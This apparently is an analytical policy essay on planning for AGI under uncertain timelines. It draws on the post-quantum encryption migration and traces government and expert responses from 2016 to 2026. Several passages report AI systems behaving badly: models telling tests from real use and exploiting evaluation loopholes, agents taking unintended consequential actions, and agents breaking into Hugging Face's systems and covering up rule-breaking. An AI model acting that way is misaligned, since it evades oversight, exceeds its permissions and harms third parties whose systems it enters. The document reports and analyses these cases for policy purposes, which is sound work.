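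Brundage also came to think that timelines matter for persuasion, because most policymakers won't act unless they believe a problem is urgent. Seifert, in *Most policymakers cannot feel a higher sense of urgency*, doubts that forecasts can convince them of this. Experts on dozens of subjects constantly tell decision-makers that catastrophe will come within two to four years unless they act, and decision-makers take their priorities largely from a few close confidants. An adviser whom a minister already trusts may therefore do more to get AGI onto the agenda than another forecast with an earlier date.

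## Quantum code-breaking: a deadline set without a known date

Governments have already had to plan for a machine without knowing when it will arrive. Quantum computers use quantum physics to solve certain problems far faster than ordinary computers can, and a large enough one could break the encryption that protects most of the internet. No quantum computer that large is known to exist. In 2022 the United States told its agencies to prepare for one, and in 2026 it brought the most important deadlines forward.

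### What a quantum computer could break

Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never communicated agree on a secret key over an open line. One computer publishes a number and keeps a related number private, and the method is safe only while nobody can work out the private number from the public one. The two common families, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, rely on problems that would take an ordinary computer far too long to solve. In 1994 Peter Shor published an algorithm that would let a quantum computer solve both quickly. Post-quantum cryptography instead relies on problems that researchers believe are hard for both kinds of computer.

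The owner of a code-breaking machine could forge digital signatures, which computers use to check who sent a message or wrote a software update. Forgery isn't possible until the machine exists, but secrets are at risk earlier because a spy can copy encrypted traffic now, store it and read it years later. New encryption in 2040 would not protect a diplomatic cable copied in 2026. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* that the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles American signals intelligence, warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted traffic.

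*Quantum Computing* (2026), from Congress's auditors at the GAO, notes that some experts expect a code-breaking quantum computer within 10 to 20 years. Estimates vary widely because nobody knows how fast engineers will add qubits, the computer's basic units, or how many an attack will need.

### Mosca's inequality

In *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* (2015), the mathematician Michele Mosca argued that migration must finish before the machine exists, and sooner still for data that must stay secret for a long time. He devised a simple test of whether an organisation has left the change too late, using three numbers: *x*, the years the data must stay secret; *y*, the years migration takes; and *z*, the years until the machine exists.

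Suppose an agency starts today. Just before it finishes, *y* years from now, it is still sending some data under the old encryption, and those data must stay secret for another *x* years. A spy who copied them can read them *z* years from now. The agency is therefore already too late to protect everything if

*x* + *y* > *z*

Suppose an agency's data must stay secret for 10 years and its migration to new encryption will take 8, for a total of 18. If a quantum computer that can break the old encryption arrives in 15 years, the agency is three years late. Anything it sends under the old encryption between years 5 and 8 will become readable while it still needs to be secret. If the data need to stay secret for only 5 years, the total is 13 and the agency has two years to spare.

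Those two years are less reassuring when *z* is treated as a distribution. If the wait follows the lognormal curve used earlier for AGI, with a median of 15 years and the narrow spread (*s* = 0.5), there is about a 50% chance that it lasts between 10 and 20 years. The table gives the resulting chance that an agency starting today is already too late.

| How long data must stay secret | Migration takes 8 years | Migration takes 4 years |
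|---|---|---|
| 0 years (most signatures) | 10% | 0.4% |
| 5 years | 39% | 15% |
| 10 years | 64% | 45% |
| 25 years | 94% | 91% |

The agency with five-year secrets passed the test on the median date, but it has a 39% chance of failing. The agency with 25-year secrets would hardly improve its odds by halving its migration time, because a machine that arrives in 15 years would expose even what the agency sends today. It should move its most sensitive systems first and worry less about when it finishes the rest.

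A sceptic who puts the machine's median arrival 25 years away would still find a 71% chance that the agency with 25-year secrets and an eight-year migration is too late. The sceptic therefore agrees with the believer that the agency should start now, even though their estimates of the arrival date differ by a decade. This lead-time argument for early action is strongest when the remedy can't be sped up. The Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Computing* contrasts encryption with a software bug, which engineers can patch after they find it. Replacing broken encryption takes years unless a substitute is already in place.

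The inequality does not distinguish a late agency that exposes one file from one that exposes a million, and it leaves out the cost of migration. It also treats *y* as known, though few organisations have done such a migration before.

### What the United States ordered

In May 2022 President Biden signed a national security memorandum that set a goal of removing as much of the quantum risk as feasible by 2035. It gave no date for the arrival of a quantum computer that could break current encryption. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian encryption standards, published the first replacements in 2024: ML-KEM for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for digital signatures.

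President Trump shortened part of the schedule in June 2026. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, an executive order, sets dates for agencies' most sensitive systems. Two days later the White House budget office issued instructions for carrying it out, in a memo by its director, Vought (2026), in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. National security systems follow separate NSA rules. The main dates as of early December 2026 are:

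| Date | Requirement |
|---|---|
| From 1 January 2027 | New purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms |
| End of 2030 | Agencies' most sensitive systems must use post-quantum methods to agree keys |
| End of 2031 | The same systems must use post-quantum signatures |
| 2035 | Agencies should finish migrating their remaining systems |

Only key agreement on the most sensitive systems must meet the order's 2030 deadline, and Vought's memo gives agencies until 2035 for the rest, although *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes the order as moving the deadline for the federal transition from 2035 to 2030. Setting the deadline for signatures a year later makes sense under Mosca's inequality, because *x*, the time data must stay secret, is usually zero for a signature.

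NIST's timetable reaches well beyond the government, since companies build products to its standards. It deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size after 2030 (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026) and disallows them after 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026).

Even an agency that meets these dates may be too late to protect some of its data. If the machine arrives in 10 to 20 years, a message sent under the old encryption at the end of 2030 will stay secret for roughly 6 to 16 years. One sent at the end of 2035 may stay secret for only a year. Vought's memo partly allows for this by prioritizing systems whose data will still be sensitive in 2030.

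### Progress and cost

Migration has gone furthest where a few companies can update software for everyone. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, reports that most web servers and browsers now support ML-KEM, as do the messaging services Signal and iMessage. Post-quantum signatures are much rarer, because engineers prioritized the threat from stored traffic.

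Federal agencies have done worse. GAO checked 24 of them against three preparatory practices and found that none had fully carried them out. They lacked cryptographic expertise, ways to list their vulnerable systems and identify the money they needed, and plans for testing. GAO finished the original, non-public version in September 2025, more than three years after the 2022 memorandum. Some agencies have probably improved since, but under Vought's schedule, agencies will still be working on their inventories in 2027. Agencies had not done most of the preliminary work, even with a deadline set thirteen years ahead, a responsible office and a published remedy.

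The total cost is also uncertain, because agencies can't price the replacement of vulnerable encryption they haven't located. Vought tells agencies to save money by switching encryption when they replace hardware or move to cloud services anyway, which works only with enough notice. The NSA warns that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later, so an agency that buys such equipment now may have to pay twice.

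### An attack from another direction

On 2 December 2026 the NSA urged the operators of national security systems to speed up at once because of AI. In a joint statement with two other federal cyber offices, it said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, and did not say which encryption was affected.

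Cryptographers have tried to work out the rest from the advisory. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves, which much of the internet uses, are probably broken or much weaker than thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure. The advisory favours larger curves and longer RSA keys, but earlier NSA guidance did too, with no new attack to explain it. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier has heard from a reliable source that one of these curves is broken in the cryptographers' sense, which can fall well short of a usable attack. The public evidence doesn't settle the matter. Either way, Hurst points out, the advice is to finish the migration and make it easy to change algorithms again.

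If Valsorda is right, forecasts of quantum computers covered only one of the ways the old encryption could be broken. In Mosca's inequality, *z* should be the time until anyone breaks it by any method. For the agency with five-year secrets and an eight-year migration, the chance of being too late was 39% from quantum computers alone. An independent 10% chance that someone finds an attack for ordinary computers in the same period raises it to 45%. The migration protects against both kinds of attack, so it was a more robust policy than its designers had reason to claim.

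The dates may soon change again. On 3 December, six weeks after approving its current timetable for retiring the old methods, NIST said it would release a more aggressive one. Soghoian worries that a rushed migration will cost far more than a planned one and could take important systems down. Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, also advises a measured approach for most users, though he wants organisations with sensitive data to move faster. The agencies that used the years since 2022 to find their vulnerable systems now have a much easier job.

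### Would the same approach work for AGI?

Four conditions made it easier for governments to prepare for quantum code-breaking without knowing when it would become possible: officials could define the harm, they knew of a remedy, particular agencies were responsible, and there was little organised opposition.

The harm from quantum code-breaking is unusually specific. Vought lists the vulnerable algorithms by name, and an agency can search its systems for them. Nobody can write such a list for AGI, because its possible harms range from unemployment to the loss of human control and its definition is disputed. Some narrower dangers from AI are easier to specify. A government can say fairly exactly what it would mean for a model to break into a power company's network, and it can plan for that without a theory of AGI.

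Responsibility is the easiest condition to reproduce for AGI. The June order put the White House budget office and the National Cyber Director in charge, made NIST responsible for technical guidance, and gave each agency 30 days to name a person to lead its migration. AGI affects defence, employment, commerce and public health, so it is harder to choose a single body to take charge, but a government could still do so. GAO's findings suggest this would help less than one might hope.

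Opposition would be harder to avoid with AGI. Eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, publicly backed the faster migration, as Paoletto (2026) reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. Migration costs them money, but it doesn't stop them from selling anything, and their customers want encryption that works. Strict AGI rules would restrict the product itself, which many people want. Hiring government staff to test models is closer to the quantum case because it takes little away from anyone.

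The comparison fails most seriously because AGI's risks have no tested remedy. Agencies can migrate to post-quantum encryption after cryptographers spent a decade of public review trying to break the candidates. They could do this without a quantum computer because they knew from Shor's algorithm what the machine would do. Developers can train and monitor today's AI models, imperfectly, but nobody has shown that these methods will control a system more capable than its supervisors, and nobody can precisely describe the attack to test them against.

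The encryption remedy is arguably unproven too. On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found with unreleased Claude models, that in theory weakens the mathematics behind both ML-KEM and ML-DSA. At the sizes used in practice, it is far slower than known attacks, as Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*. A panel of 21 cryptographers estimated that the number of quantum operations needed has at least 302 digits, though it expects the attack to improve. The result does expose a weakness in the plan, because ML-KEM and ML-DSA both rely on the mathematics of lattices, and HQC, the backup NIST has chosen for agreeing keys, is unfinished, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026). But cryptographers could calculate within days of the algorithm's publication how far the attack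 was from being practical, whereas researchers who find a flaw in a method of controlling AI have no similar way to measure how much safety is left.

A full remedy for AGI would take *r* years to discover and *d* years to put in place. For encryption, NIST's selection process alone took ten years, even though it began with candidates that Mosca already called viable in 2015. AGI has no close counterpart to stored traffic, so *x* is roughly zero and the test becomes *r* + *d* > *z*, with *r* unknown. With a median wait of 10 years and the middling spread, a measure that takes five years to build has a 24% chance of coming too late. Adding five years of research raises that chance to 50%.

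When *r* is unknown, governments have more reason to start research early and less reason to set a compliance deadline. A government can set a date for staffing a testing agency or securing its own networks, because people know how to do both. But it can't usefully order anyone to adopt a method of controlling AGI by 2030 when nobody has identified one yet.

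## Expert warnings and government attention, 2016 to 2026

Officials could prepare for quantum code-breaking because they knew what a quantum computer would do from a published algorithm. For AGI they have had to rely much more on the judgement of experts, who disagree. In 2016 the White House considered warnings about superintelligence and decided that they should have little effect on policy. In 2023, after further warnings and the success of ChatGPT, the British government held an international summit on AI safety and set up an institute to test frontier models.

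### The White House report of 2016

In 2016 the Obama administration held five public workshops on AI and collected 161 written responses. It published its conclusions that October in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The Council, which coordinates science policy across the federal government, defined general AI as a system at least as advanced as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. It saw a "broad chasm" between the AI of the day and general AI, and agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. It concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy".

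Besides citing the distant date, the Council argued that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It said the best way to prepare for speculative dangers was to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already posed, and to fund research on more distant capabilities. Advocates of "no regrets" measures make much the same argument today. The argument was a good one in 2016, when nobody had built anything like a frontier model for governments to test. It is weaker once a government can choose a measure that helps mainly if the fears are justified, such as holding back a model until officials have tested it.

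The forecast had less support than the Council implied. In a covering letter, President Obama's science adviser, John Holdren, and his chief technology officer, Megan Smith, called it "very unlikely" that machines would match broad human intelligence within 20 years. But the Council cited a survey of AI researchers by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in which half the respondents thought general AI at least 50% likely by 2040, then 24 years away. On the lognormal curve used earlier, a median wait of 24 years implies a 36% chance of arrival within 20 years with the narrow spread and 43% with the middling one, which few people would call very unlikely.

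The Council had reasons to discount the survey. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, predicted in 1957 that computers would outplay people at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years. A review of 50 years of technology forecasts had found that those looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than a coin toss. But if forecasts are that poor, AGI could come early as well as late, which is a reason to take seriously a wide range of dates around 2040, including many early ones.

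The Council did want officials to watch for signs that general AI was getting closer. Researchers had suggested three kinds of milestone to it:

- success at broad, loosely structured tasks, such as a robot that cleans a house as well as a person does;
- a single method that does work for which engineers had needed several;
- progress on specific problems such as transfer learning, in which a system that has learned to translate English into Spanish can quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian.

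Language models have since passed the second and third milestones. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), most leading systems now use one design, the transformer, which has improved translation, image recognition and speech recognition. The Council asked a subcommittee to track the milestones and report to senior officials, but did not say what anyone should do when AI reached one.

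People who worried about superintelligence were divided over the White House report. *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), from MIRI, an institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, called it "very promising" because the White House had acknowledged the debate and recommended long-term research. Hibbard's *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016) objected to the report's comparison of AI with mobile computing. Hibbard suspected that officials knew the comparison was an understatement but didn't want to alarm the public.

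### From ChatGPT to Bletchley Park

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and a more capable model, GPT-4, the following March. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly, but no leading laboratory paused.

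In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement signed by leading AI scientists and the heads of several AI companies. The signatories declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement included no date or policy, so people with very different timelines could easily sign it, but it gave governments no specific action to take.

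Britain hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to IAPP's *Global AI Governance Law and Policy*, representatives of more than 25 territories, including China, the European Union and the United States, signed the Bletchley Declaration on cooperation over frontier AI. They emphasised misuse, loss of control and cybersecurity, and also recognised AI's effects on human rights, fairness and privacy.

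The British government also set up the AI Safety Institute, the first such body backed by a state. Its mission was to minimise "surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gives three reasons for the state to do its own testing. Companies test their own models, but to no common standard. Some tests require secret knowledge that only governments hold, such as knowledge about weapons. And officials cannot write good rules for a technology they don't understand.

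None of these three reasons depends on when AGI will arrive. An official who expected it in 2060 could accept them all, which probably made the institute easier to agree on than a pause. The institute is the clearest real case of the "building capacity" option in the earlier worked example, and it was running within a year of ChatGPT's release.

### What the warnings changed and what ChatGPT changed

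Governments would have paid attention to AI even without the letters, because hundreds of millions of people were starting to use a new technology. The letters therefore did not necessarily lead to the summit and the institute, even though they came first. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) makes a similar point about investment. Critics say that talk of extinction increased the hype around AI and the money going into it. The paper's simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the interest and the investment, which in turn made more people worry about extinction.

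A comparison with 2016 supports this account. The Council noted then that influential industry leaders had recently voiced fears of superintelligence, but it decided that policy should barely change. When similar warnings came in 2023, any minister could try an AI product, and several governments acted within months. The comparison is imperfect because the people giving the warnings had also changed. By 2023 they included some of the scientists who had developed the technology and the executives who were selling it.

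ChatGPT probably explains why governments acted in 2023, and the expert warnings explain much of why they chose to focus on frontier risks, though nobody has measured either effect. A popular chatbot gives officials obvious reasons to think about privacy, copyright, cheating in schools and jobs, but much less reason to hold a summit about losing control of future systems or to found an institute to avoid being surprised by them. By the time of the summit, politicians had discussed existential risk in the White House, in Downing Street and from the president's lectern in the European Parliament, according to *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public discusses risk.

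### The British institute since 2023

In February 2025 the government renamed the body the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), the responsible minister, told Parliament in *AI Security Institute* that the new name better described what the staff had always done. They would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and a new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. Their work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias, and other parts of the department would continue to deal with discrimination.

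In *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*, Thian saw a real change of direction, from building reliable and ethical AI to fighting crime and security threats. The criminal misuse team was new, but the institute kept the part of its work most relevant to AGI. Kyle told Parliament that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and that the country must not ignore this risk even though nobody yet knew its extent.

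The government has since used the institute's measurements to argue for action. In September 2026 the AI minister told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that most of the newest models were ahead of even that trend. He also described incidents over the summer in which AI agents, left alone for hours or days to complete a task, had taken consequential actions that their operators did not intend. OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute had all reported such incidents, which suggests that a government that tests dangerous systems takes on some of the risk of running them.

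Five weeks later the government announced a package of measures, which the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) presents as protection against increasingly powerful AI. Muncaster's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026) reports that the measures include changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents. The plans came almost three years after the institute was set up, and just after incidents that were easier to show to Parliament than a forecast.

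The UK's AI Security Institute is a research body, not a regulator, and it works in partnership with the companies whose models it tests. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese developments while having to act carefully as calls for regulation grow. Part of the difficulty is that, if companies give access voluntarily, the institute has reason to avoid antagonising them. A government that wants binding rules may therefore need another body to enforce them. The United States faced a similar choice when it took up pre-release testing in 2026.

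### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Critics often object that this attention comes at the expense of people whom AI is already harming. Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo raised a version of this objection in *Nature* in 2016. In June 2023, a month after the extinction statement, *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI posed risks today. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna argued that the focus on speculative dangers suits technology companies, which would rather discuss a hypothetical superintelligence than the biased or unreliable products they sell now.

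*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee found apocalyptic fears about AI exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation. The committee did not rule out catastrophe, however, and noted the lack of early-warning indicators. The article goes further than the Lords and argues that wealthy countries' fear of extinction draws investment into the digital economy while people in poorer countries suffer the harm. It gives the example of misinformation campaigns in Kenya that predate large language models.

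*Big bang, low bar* replies to the *Nature* editorial with the risk-management principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Showing that extinction is unlikely or speculative is therefore not enough to dismiss the risk. This answers the editors' claim that the subject deserves no serious discussion, but it doesn't settle which subject a minister with one bill to introduce this year should choose.

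The argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms also depends on a causal link that its supporters rarely establish. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* considers whether each supposed effect has happened, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it really takes attention from present harms. The criticism of technology executives holds up best. Executives who oppose regulation and recommend that companies regulate themselves may well delay action on present harms, but they could do that without mentioning extinction. OpenAI's restrictive agreements with its staff, another example from the debate, seem to have discouraged discussion of all kinds of harm.

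### The experiments of Hoes and Gilardi

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people worry less about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They balanced the samples for ideology and gender and assigned participants to four groups. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in subject but not in style.

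Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed ratings of immediate harms compared with the control group. A distraction effect would appear as a negative number. The p-value, adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect.

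| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, 1 to 5 | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

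Only one of the seven numbers is negative, and it narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold. The larger third experiment did not reproduce it. The headlines did raise participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause extinction, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Participants in every group still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

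This is good evidence against the idea that individual readers have a fixed amount of worry, but much weaker evidence about governments. A participant can rate both dangers highly without giving anything up, but a legislature has limited days for debate and a ministry has limited staff. The participants also saw five headlines once, whereas lobbyists and advisers can press one subject on a legislator for years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, similarly points out that the experiments do not show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. Testing that would require tracking committee hearings, budgets and appointments before and after 2023.

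Two cases suggest what such a study might find. Kyle stressed that the British institute's work was not about bias, and Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects from their 2026 edition after covering them in 2025. Someone worried about crowding out could cite both cases, but other bodies took on those subjects each time. Much of the British institute's added work was on crime and national security, which are hardly speculative concerns, so if anything displaced bias there, it was security more than the risk of extinction.

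There is also some doubt about how much attention the extinction message attracts. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for campaigning organisations, conclude that it has not mobilised the public for long. People avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't easily connect the danger to their own lives. They respond more to messages about jobs, relationships and mental health.

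### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley also asked for a shared account of the evidence, loosely modelled on scientific climate assessments. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the most cited researchers in AI, chairs the resulting *International AI Safety Report*. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

More than 30 people write the report, and outside specialists review the early drafts. A fuller draft then goes to senior scientific advisers, civil society groups, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The panel gives only technical feedback, and the companies comment on drafts but do not approve them. The writers have the final say on the content and recommend no policies. The British institute helps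 run the secretariat.

Bengio and colleagues organise the work around what they call the "evidence dilemma". AI's abilities change quickly, while evidence about its effects takes time to collect. A government that acts early may entrench measures that don't work or do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave its people exposed.

The two sides of the dilemma are not always equally serious. In the earlier worked example, acting early had large drawbacks if it meant strict rules and small ones if it meant building capacity. The dilemma also assumes that good evidence will arrive if a government waits, but some of it is becoming harder to get. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. If a government postpones testing until the evidence improves,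 the tests may become less informative in the meantime.

The 2026 edition describes where experts disagree, as economists do over jobs, and each section lists gaps in the evidence. Its contributors include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned of catastrophe, and Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. No single forecast could represent all of their views. For progress up to 2030, the edition presents four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), ranging from stagnation to acceleration, along with forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress will plateau, continue at its recent pace or speed up dramatically.

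This is honest, and it gives a minister a sensible set of futures to test a plan against, but it does not show how likely each one is. A plan that works under stagnation and fails under acceleration may be acceptable if acceleration has a 2% chance, and reckless if it has a 40% chance.

The writers' larger problem is that AI is advancing faster than they can report on it. In February 2026 they reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. That spring, METR estimated the figure for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos at about three hours. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl had already acknowledged the problem in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an article introducing an interim update to the report's first edition.

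At the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), scientists draft assessments over several years, and government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. This process is slow and lets governments soften the wording, but they find it hard to disown a summary they have approved. The AI report can come out quickly and state what its writers think the evidence supports, but any government is free to ignore it. Climate scientists also have more settled physical theory and long measurement records, so they can attach probabilities to many of their findings with more confidence than anyone can to an AI scenario.

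### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly set up a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 experts come from all regions of the world, and its scope is much broader than that of the *International AI Safety Report* and includes human rights, the economy, culture and the environment. Tony Oweke once represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he writes that the panel is in a difficult position because governments need assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. He thinks climate and biodiversity bodies have shown how much balancing these needs can achieve, and that institutions lose their authority without that balance.

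The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026, days before the UN's first global meeting on AI governance. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the main problem it describes is again the evidence dilemma, in which policymakers need evidence to govern AI but may be too late to act by the time that evidence is clear. Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) reports that the panel also found that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months. The British institute's five-month figure for cyber tasks falls within that range.

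Critics found political choices in the panel's apparently neutral language. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces official definitions of AI from the OECD through the European Union to the UN, and argues that each revision made the people who design AI less visible. A government that adopts such a definition may find it harder to hold a company responsible. Forecasts of when AGI will "arrive" can similarly make its timing seem outside human control, even though companies are deciding how fast to build it.

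During the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the incident, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). In it, Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, says that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it were all present in a real system. The immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. The panel worries more that companies' current training methods can produce agents that pursue their own goals, deliberately break safety rules and cover it up.

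Only seven months earlier, in the February edition, Bengio and colleagues had written that current systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because they used the term to mean a situation with no clear way to regain control, and people did stop the agents at Hugging Face. Still, a minister who had read only the February edition would have been badly prepared for the later finding.

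The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it rightly does not treat the lack of a prediction as evidence that AI will stay controllable. The White House came close to making that mistake in 2016, when it moved from "experts see no clear path" to "very unlikely within 20 years".

### The superintelligence statement of October 2025

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Bengio and Hinton were among the signatories. The institute had asked in 2023 for a pause of at least six months, but the ban proposed in 2025 would last until both conditions were met, however long that took.

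Because the ban is tied to conditions, it doesn't require a forecast. It would apply in time if superintelligence is two years away, and would prohibit something nobody can yet do if it is 50 years away. But officials would still have to decide which projects count as developing superintelligence, and a company could describe the same training run as work on a better assistant. The condition for lifting the ban is also hard to meet, because experts who cannot agree on whether AGI is near may never agree that superintelligence is safe. A legislature should therefore treat the ban as possibly permanent.

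A month earlier the same institute had helped gather about 80 officials, academics and company staff at the US Capitol to discuss AGI. Participants broadly agreed that uncertainty itself strengthens the case for planning early, and they favoured milder steps that would be useful whenever AGI arrives. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) lists policy options that the organisation drew from the discussion and its own later analysis, and which participants did not necessarily endorse. The options include government testing, contingency plans, war games and a national coordination centre modelled partly on the one for counterterrorism.

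Greater uncertainty about when AGI will arrive favours an early start only in some circumstances. It does so when the median wait is much longer than a measure's lead time, because a broader spread of possible dates then makes it more likely that the measure will come too late. When the median wait is shorter than the lead time, a broader spread makes it more likely that there is still time. Uncertainty about whether a measure works can also be a reason to wait.

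### What to infer when experts disagree

When experts disagree, policymakers should first find out what they disagree about. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions, so more data alone may not settle the argument. Sarma and colleagues advise asking whether the experts differ over facts, theories or values. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), a critique of that year's most alarming predictions, offers a starting point by tracing those predictions to a chain of three claims: AI will improve itself explosively, this will produce superintelligence, and the superintelligence will have lethal aims. Someone who doubts the first claim can still support measuring how much AI research AI now does, since that would show whether they are wrong.

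Officials can also easily count the same opinion several times. Bengio signed the 2023 letter, the extinction statement and the 2025 statement, chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel. His views deserve attention, and many other people contributed to each of these, but the five are not independent sources.

Company forecasts raise the same problem, and the companies also have a financial interest in them. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI will arrive within five years, and the head of an AI company has a 90% chance of predicting this if it is true and a 60% chance if it is false, because the prediction attracts investors either way. Hearing the prediction should raise the official's estimate only to 27%. Five such predictions would raise it to 65% if they were independent, but they aren't, because the company heads have the same incentives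 and read much of the same evidence. A single government test result that would occur 60% of the time if AGI were near and 10% if it weren't would raise the estimate from 20% to 60%. These probabilities are invented, but they show how a source's motives can weaken its statement as evidence without making it worthless. The European Commission later relied on company forecasts without any such adjustment.

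Actions that companies take at their own expense are more informative than their leaders' predictions. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Safeguards cost money and annoy some customers, and a firm that only wanted attention could have issued a press release without adding them. OpenAI and Anthropic also reported incidents in 2026 that embarrassed them. Company warnings about extinction are harder to interpret because they may invite regulation but also advertise a powerful product.

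Like companies, safety institutes and campaigners have something to gain, since they depend on funders who believe the danger is real. The Future of Life Institute published the letters and also paid for the Capitol event. Academics who made their names as sceptics have reputations to protect. Even RAND's review of AGI forecasting has an unusual connection to the industry. Sarma and colleagues disclose that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of it, under the direction of researchers who checked and revised the text. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

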